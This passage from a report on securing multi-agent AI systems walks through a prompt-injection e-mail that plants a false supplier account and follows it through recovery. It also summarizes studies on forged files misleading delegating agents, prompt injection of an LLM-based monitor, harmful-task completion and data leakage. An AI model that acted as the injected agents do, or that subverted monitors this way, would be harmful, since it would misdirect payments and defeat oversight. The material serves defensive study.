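Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. *MemTX* (2026), a design for repairing agents' memories, labels each tool as reversible or not, and acknowledges that this fails for a refund that becomes final once it settles. The company could deliberately allow time for reversal by holding the first payment to any new account for a day.

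The approval must also apply to one exact action. Once the clerk approves a payment of 4,200 euros to the account ending in 31, an ordinary program should reject the order if any detail changes. If the clerk doesn't answer, the payment should wait.

The rules for stopping an action can be looser than the rules for allowing one. For example, any detector could put a payment on hold, but only the clerk could release it. A false alarm would then usually just delay a payment, so the company could tolerate many more false alarms than if each one cut off an agent. An attacker could still cause trouble by triggering hundreds of holds, so the company needs a way to sort the held payments by amount and due date.

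### What a defense has to trust

BlindGuard and SAIGuard learn from runs that their operators believe to be normal. If an attacker was already active during those runs, the detector may learn to accept the attack. Operators also have to trust that their logs are complete and that each message came from the agent named in it. A new agent or a new route can invalidate what the detector learned.

A central monitor can observe more than a check inside one agent, and can connect events that look harmless separately. But Yang and colleagues warn that it concentrates sensitive information and control. An intruder in the company's monitor could read every invoice, hide alarms, or have honest agents cut off. If the monitor uses a language model, a prompt injection could change its verdict, as with SecCard's judge. Attackers have already exploited security tools, as when the scanner that LiteLLM ran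 as a safety check stole its publishing token. Yang and colleagues found little direct research on attacks against the control systems of agent networks, so it is hard to say how well existing designs would resist them.

The company can limit what an intruder gains by taking over its monitor. The monitor should hold no bank credentials, and its only power over payments should be to delay them. Agents and the monitor should send their logs to a separate system that lets them add entries but not change or delete any. The payment program should keep making its own checks even if the monitor reports no problems or stops responding.

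### Stopping the agents and revoking their authority

Suppose these defenses fail. On Monday, a fraudulent e-mail makes the mail-reading agent save a false bank account for a supplier. On Tuesday, the orchestrator includes the account in a summary that it gives to ten temporary agents, and a hurried clerk approves the account. On Wednesday, the payments agent sends two payments of 4,200 euros to the account. On Friday, the real supplier asks for its money.

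The false account is now in the memory store, the summary, the temporary agents' notes and the list of approved accounts, and the outside supplier checker may have a copy too. Deleting the e-mail or replacing the mail-reading agent would not remove those copies. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery because stopping further spread does not undo what the attack has already changed.

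The company should first block transfers at the bank, then stop the agents. It should save their logs, messages and files before shutting anything down, because it will need them to trace the attack.

Stopping an agent does not cancel its credentials. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) treats immediate revocation as the main means of containing a suspected compromise. The company has to revoke the orchestrator's credentials and every token that the orchestrator gave to the temporary agents. Revoking the orchestrator's credentials may not cancel those tokens, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been revoked. The company therefore needs a record of who received authority from whom. Narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens limit the damage if the company misses any.

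### Tracing and restoring records

The next step is to find everything that came from the e-mail. If the memory store records the source of each entry, a program can start with the false account and follow the links to every summary, copy and action based on it. MemTX revokes the false belief and quarantines summaries and copies until the system can rebuild them from sound sources. It reverses tool actions where possible and records the rest as damage it cannot undo.

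This works only for links that the system recorded. MemTX cannot repair a conclusion whose source nobody recorded, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures a rollback only against the affected records that investigators have found. The company should therefore also search all its files for the false account number and treat anything the affected agents wrote since Monday as suspect, even if it never mentions the number. It should also ask the supplier-checking firm to search its own records.

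To restore the memory, the company could go back to Sunday's copy, which removes the false account along with a week of genuine invoices, or repair only the affected entries, which keeps the genuine work but may miss some of them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one selective method that improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, though some faults came back. A cautious company could restore Sunday's copy and then reprocess the week's genuine invoices with payments switched off, so that it doesn't pay anyone twice.

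Restoring the memory does not recover the money. The company should immediately ask the bank to recall both transfers, but the thief may have emptied the account by Friday. The company still owes the real supplier 8,400 euros, and it cannot take back any data the agents sent out.

A payment is easier to repair before it is sent. *MemLineage* (2026) demonstrates a program that checks where each part of a payment order came from. If an attacker supplied the recipient but a trusted bill names the right one, the program substitutes the bill's details and continues. If the only evidence comes from outside sources, it refuses to pay. The repair requires a trusted bill, and the demonstration covers only four prepared cases.

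There is little evidence about how well any of this works after a real compromise. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also calls recovery an open problem.

### Testing before restarting

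The company should test the repaired system in an isolated copy, with a simulated bank in place of the real one. It could resend the original e-mail to see whether the attack still works. It should also request a payment to the affected supplier in several different wordings, because a search for the account number can miss a summary that describes the account without quoting it. Old tokens, including those of the temporary agents, should no longer work.

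If the tests succeed, the company can restart the agents one at a time. The mail-reading agent can go first, while the clerk makes payments by hand. The payments agent can go last, with a low daily limit. If the false account reappears, a copy has survived, and the company has to stop payments and resume the search.

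## How these systems are tested and what security frameworks cover

If the original e-mail no longer works on the repaired system, the invoice company knows it has blocked that attack. It still doesn't know whether the weakness lay in the mail-reading agent alone or in how the agents work together, so it can't tell whether to replace a model or add checks between agents. To find out, it has to compare the system with a version that differs in only one respect.

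### Comparing a team with a single agent

When an attack could also work on a single agent, the tester runs it on one agent and on the team, with the same task and data. If the attack succeeds equally often on both, the team's weakness comes from the individual agents. If it succeeds more often on the team, interaction between the agents has made the weakness worse.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, made this comparison using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They asked the agent questions about 180 invented facts, each with two possible answers. In one version of the attack, the agent had to find the answer among 35 files, five of which were forgeries supporting the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

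| Who read the files | Wrong answers out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, alone | 136 |
| Haiku 4.5, reporting to Opus 5 | 75 |
| A second Opus 5, reporting to the first | 0 |

The errors came from delegating to a weaker model, not from delegation itself, since Opus 5 did just as well when it delegated to a copy of itself. The team did far worse than Opus 5 alone but much better than Haiku 4.5 alone. The paper's subtitle describes this as a break that appears only in a multi-agent system, which is true only if the alternative is using Opus 5 for everything.

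Haiku 4.5's reports may explain part of the damage. When Opus 5 opened the forged files itself, it noted the missing reference line every time. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. The team gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. This is only a correlation, and it didn't hold for another kind of forgery, a false note from a senior archivist.

The two runs differed in their instructions as well as in the number of agents. An agent working alone had to choose between two named answers, while an orchestrator wrote its own instructions and tended to ask for a summary. Wang and Mannby could match the wording only in a simpler system they had built themselves.

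The same study found a clear case of an inherited weakness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A forged correction notice misled the main model in 172 of 180 cases when it worked alone and in all 180 when it delegated, so extra checks between the agents would have been nearly useless.

How much a team adds to the risk also depends on the model. In *ORBIT* (2026), Qwen3-235B completed 17% of harmful browser tasks alone and 36% in a star network, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none alone.

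### Changing one relation

Some properties exist only between agents, such as whether an agent trusts a subordinate more than a peer. Testing them requires keeping all the agents in place and changing only the relation between them.

Wang and Mannby tested agents with a false report whose text was identical in every run. Agents accepted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as the result of a task they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 cases (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from how the report arrived. With only 39 peer cases, the true acceptance rate for peer messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 61%, still well below 85%.

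Given this result, the invoice company's orchestrator might examine the supplier checker's verdict more critically if the orchestrator's program presented it as a message from another firm instead of as a tool result. The company would have to test this on its own system, because false reports from peers still succeeded almost half the time.

### What 44 evaluations compared

Few security evaluations of multi-agent systems compare the team with a single agent or test the effect of changing a relation between agents. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was such an evaluation. In 21 of them, at least one attack had a single-agent counterpart, but only six of these works compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a team, but not whether using a team made the attack worse. In 36 works, some of which were also among the 21, the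 right test was to change a relation between agents, and 12 did so.

These counts depend on what the reviewers classed as an evaluation. For example, the reviewers cite *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, which compares teams of agents with a single agent, but don't count it among the 44. Adding it would not change the overall pattern.

A bigger gap the audit found is that 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the same agents from start to finish. The other two let agents create new ones, but only under a single administrator. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence about how systems admit a stranger's agent, how trust in it should change, or whether removing its access works. The invoice company faces all three problems with its outside supplier checker.

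Many of the studies would also be hard to repeat. Only 18 gave the exact number of agents, and 32 gave information about the models. Twenty examined full records of what the agents did, but just one of those reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without such a graph, a log may show that one agent read a malicious message and another later misused a tool, but not that the first event led to the second. Even a graph doesn't prove the cause, so Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected step changed or removed.

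### What an attack success rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 works calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. Suppose the invoice company tests its four agents in 100 runs, each starting with one malicious e-mail. The mail-reading agent obeys the e-mail in 40 runs and passes the instruction to the orchestrator. The orchestrator obeys in 20 of those and passes it to the payments agent, which sends the money in four runs.

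| What the tester counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages that the recipient obeyed | 64 of 160 | 40% |
| Agents that obeyed | 64 of 400 | 16% |
| Runs in which any agent obeyed | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Runs in which money was lost | 4 of 100 | 4% |

The 160 messages consist of 100 e-mails, 40 messages to the orchestrator and 20 orders to the payments agent. Two of the rates are equal but count different events, and neither measures how often the company lost money, which happened in only 4% of runs. If another company reported a 40% rate and meant stolen payments, its rate of theft would be ten times as high.

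Recording where each attack stops makes the rates easier to interpret. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* recorded this for 160 requests for harmful code, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The requests came from a malicious user, not from text hidden in a document.

| Arrangement | Refused while planning | Refused after delegation | Some harmful actions | Harmful task completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
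|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 58% |
| Orchestrator and one worker, one step at a time | 37.5% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 70% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 14.4% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 42% |

The two teams completed nearly the same share of harmful tasks, but that figure alone does not show two differences between them. The team with specialists refused far fewer requests at the start and relied more on its workers to refuse later. It was also much worse at ordinary work.

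A low rate can also mean that the agents are incompetent. In the same study, agents operating a desktop computer completed between 2% and 9% of harmful tasks but at most 2% of ordinary ones. A more capable model might be more dangerous in the same setup, so security tests should always report how well the system does its normal job.

Which events a test counts as leaks can reverse its result. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared one agent with a pair on the same tasks, using five models from 2024. The tasks involved private records, most of which the agents didn't need. The final answer leaked private data in 43.2% of runs with one agent and 27.2% with two. Also counting unnecessary data in the pair's messages and shared memory raised the pair's rate to 68.9%.

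Both figures are useful, but for different purposes. The pair is better for a customer who sees only the final answer, but not for a company worried about an intruder in its message broker or memory store. The paper also reports that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. This understates the result, because 41.7% is the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean but something leaked internally. Such a check would miss about 61% of the runs with any leak.

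### From the laboratory to real attacks

An attack's success rate in the laboratory estimates how often it works once someone tries it. The number of successful attacks on a company also depends on how often attackers try. At a 4% success rate, 50 attempts a year would produce about two successful attacks. Researchers also choose the attack, the model and the settings, often to make a weakness visible. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a flaw demonstrated in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems.

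Incident records show what attackers do, but they can't be used to calculate how often systems are attacked. Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed or unreported, or how many systems attackers left alone. The attackers used a software package in the LiteLLM incident and stolen tokens in the Drift incident, and did not need to deceive a chain of agents in either. Most known examples of attacks that spread from agent to agent come from experiments.

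OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, introduced a list for AI agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) described the ten risks as "not theoretical" and named a case for six of them. One case, EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers found and reported, rather than a criminal attack. The two entries that deal most directly with connected agents, on insecure communication and cascading failures, have no named case.

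### OWASP's two entries on connected agents

Entry ASI07 is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarize it as false messages between agents that misdirect whole groups of them. Palo Alto Networks explains that missing encryption, authentication or checks on meaning let an attacker alter messages, replay them or change an agent's goal. The security company Aikido lists mutual TLS, signed messages, protection against replay and authenticated discovery as remedies. Checks on meaning are important because none of these remedies would catch an account number that the mail-reading agent had misread and then signed.

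Entry ASI08 in OWASP's list is "Cascading Failures". OWASP's announcement describes false signals that pass through automated processes and do increasing harm. In Palo Alto Networks' description, the cause can be a fault or an attack. Neither description fits common-cause failures well, so a company that uses the list to plan its defenses should add those itself.

OWASP also publishes a guide to finding threats in multi-agent systems. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies several gaps in it. One gap is that a defense can cause errors. For example, a monitor that rewords messages to prevent secret coordination may remove details that the receiving agent needs. Another gap is that an agent checking a shared message board may mix up what different agents wrote.

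### Scoring sixteen frameworks

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 security frameworks in March 2026. They first wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. A generative AI model then searched it for threats that differ from those facing a single model and produced about 1,700 candidates. They organized the threats into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every item and expected an average of at least 2.

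OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. It also scored highest on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest on development and operation. The frameworks scored lowest, an average of 1.23, on non-determinism, which means that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Data leakage averaged 1.34. Five of the items were not addressed by any framework.

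These scores are a rough guide at best. An AI model generated the list of threats, and a single certified professional did the initial expert review. Some entries, such as long-term contracts with model providers, have little to do with security. According to the summary, no framework covers a majority of any category, which is inconsistent with a framework covering 65.3% of the whole list unless the two claims define coverage differently.

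The comparison measures whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works. A company could follow the top-scoring framework and still choose a filter that misses most attacks. The scores are more useful for finding omissions. If a company's framework scores poorly on data leakage, for example, the company knows it needs other guidance on that threat.

### Advice and binding rules

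Nguyen and colleagues wrote their comparison in response to a January 2026 request by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for public information about securing AI agents. The next month, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols. Neither step imposes requirements on companies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its catalog of attacks on AI systems are also voluntary, as are OWASP's lists and David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A customer can make such advice binding by writing it into a contract.

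Privacy laws are already binding, though they weren't written with agents in mind. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the US health-privacy law HIPAA and Quebec's Law 25, all of which limit the use of personal data to what a task needs. If one of the invoice company's suppliers is a self-employed person in the EU, the mail-reading agent should pass on the payment details and leave out the rest of the e-mail. The benchmark doesn't determine whether every unnecessary message between two agents breaks the law, since that depends on the law and the circumstances.

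Sending less data can also cause agents to complete fewer tasks. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter to remove unneeded private data from messages and shared memory, and tested it on 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received data they needed.
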